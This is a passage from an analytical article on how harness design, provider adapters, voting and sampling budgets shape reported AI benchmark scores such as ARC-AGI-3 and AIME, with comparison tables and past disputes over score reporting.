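It is less clear that the improvement came from revising the harness. The full version gave the agent a place to keep notes and a way to write and reuse tools, and a developer could build both into a harness that never changes. Matching the systems by actions also leaves out other resource use. The agents used their own tools 132 times per game with Claude and 197 times with Terra, and none of those calls counted as actions.

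A second set of five games, from a benchmark called EdgeBench, had a budget that is harder to get around: 12 hours of running time. The games included running a theme park and exploring dungeons. Harness scaling raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. It scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons, which is weak evidence by itself. The gain may be smaller than on ARC-AGI-3 because the time limit includes the work of revising the harness, or because the agents started with the companies' own harnesses, which were already well developed. In both sets of games, the agents revised their harness for the game they were playing, so the results don't show whether the revised harnesses would help in a different game.

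### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Published scores for the leading models have the same problem, because companies and benchmark organizations may run a model in different harnesses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The nonprofit that runs the benchmark published both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model.

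ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The lower score comes from the "standard harness", a minimal interface used for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher score comes from a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's features for long tasks. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it outgrows the available space.

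ARC Prize ran the model in both harnesses, once at each of six levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for the whole semi-private test, a set of unpublished games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
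| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter was cheaper at every level, so a larger budget can't explain its higher scores. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, and runs with the adapter were 3.66 times faster overall. Each of the twelve runs still cost more than $10,000, the per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

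The two headline scores come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Neither harness let the model make several attempts and keep the best, though quoting the highest of six runs is a mild form of selection. The adapter scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, and with one run at each level, there is little reason to believe that high effort is really better than maximum.

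OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause about five weeks earlier. It reported that the official harness discarded an earlier model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

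According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The disagreement is partly about what the scores should measure. Someone who wants to know what a customer can achieve with a model should use the features the customer would have. Someone comparing models may prefer one simple interface for all of them, but the same interface can disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, so a harness that discards it could handicap them more than a model that writes good notes. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with the simple interface. Since September, it has reported both scores.

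### Rankings that change with the harness

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the adapter. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and Astra scored 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator, had given Fable's standard score as 79% in November. The table combines these figures with those on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists 97.72% for Fable without naming the harness. That score is so far above Fable's standard one that it presumably comes from an adapter.

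| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the first column and trails it by 2.3 in the second. The second gap is smaller than the range of GPT-6 Astra's six adapter scores, so it is weak evidence about which model is better. Every model now scores so close to 100% with the adapter that those scores can't distinguish between them. Scores from the standard harness still can, but they partly reflect how well each model performs without its usual memory.

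Comparing two models on different harnesses also exaggerates progress. The Results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, so a reader could attribute the whole 92-point rise to the model. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points. The other 37 points came from switching GPT-6 to the adapter. OpenAI's test on the public games suggests that GPT-5.6 would also have scored higher with the adapter.

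Scores from the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable either. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, so the 77.5 that Claude Opus 4.8 reached in Wang and colleagues' experiment can't go into the same table. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores on the public games for systems that ARC Prize hasn't verified. One system scored 63.1% for $4,788 and another scored 5.2% for $2,912. The first carries what it has learned from one game to the next by changing the model's weights. A single attempt at its last game therefore draws on experience from all the earlier ones, which a system that starts each game afresh doesn't have.

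### Two earlier disputes

People argued about unequal budgets before agent harnesses existed. In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on the 2025 AIME. Grok 3's highest score, 93.3%, came from a majority vote over 64 answers (cons@64), while the chart showed single-attempt scores for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and other rivals. Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high when each had a single attempt.

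When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per question and 83% with a vote over 64 answers. That nine-point gap is larger than many of the differences between competing models. OpenAI showed the gain from voting as a lighter section on top of each bar, in charts that compared its own models. xAI used the same style to compare Grok with rival models, but included no such section for the rivals. The label on Grok's bar was accurate, but readers could not tell from the chart what o3-mini-high would have scored with 64 answers.

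The other case involved a single model. In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the first and simplest version of the benchmark. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, so using about 170 times as many samples raised the score by about 12 percentage points. ARC Prize published both sample counts, but news of the result often mentioned only the higher score. Neither score is o3's accuracy with a single sample, because even the lower one used six samples per task.

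### What one attempt contains

If xAI had built the 64-answer vote into a product that returned only the winning answer, an outside tester would have recorded the whole vote as one attempt. Several companies now sell something similar. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5 pro, released in August 2025, as using parallel test-time compute. Such a mode can work on several solutions at once before returning one, and its score appears in tables as pass@1.

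Suppose a model solves each task in a programming benchmark 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@5 is 83%. A company sells a "pro" version that runs the same model eight times, checks the programs with reliable tests and returns one that passes. The pro version's pass@1 is 94% (1 − 0.7^8), which is higher than the ordinary version's pass@5 because each pro attempt counts as one but includes eight runs of the model.

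The value of k also doesn't count the computation that reasoning models use to revise their work within a single chain of thought. An agent can also run its own tests and repair its work before submitting. On Terminal-Bench, a single attempt could include hundreds of such steps. The result is still correctly called pass@1, because the model produces one final outcome and nothing external selects it from several. But two models compared at the same k, whether 1 or 5, may have done different amounts of work.

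Outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning. With the provider adapter, even ARC Prize passes OpenAI's reasoning back as an opaque block without reading it, though it can still record the tokens and the price. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices. This allows comparisons between companies, but it measures what a customer pays, not how many operations the hardware performed. A price cut would make a model look more efficient even if the model hadn't changed.

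The name of a reasoning setting does not reliably indicate how much a run costs. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning ($49,791) as with maximum reasoning ($26,098), and scored 27.5 points lower. This is probably because more reasoning before each move reduces the number of moves needed, and each move requires another paid request.
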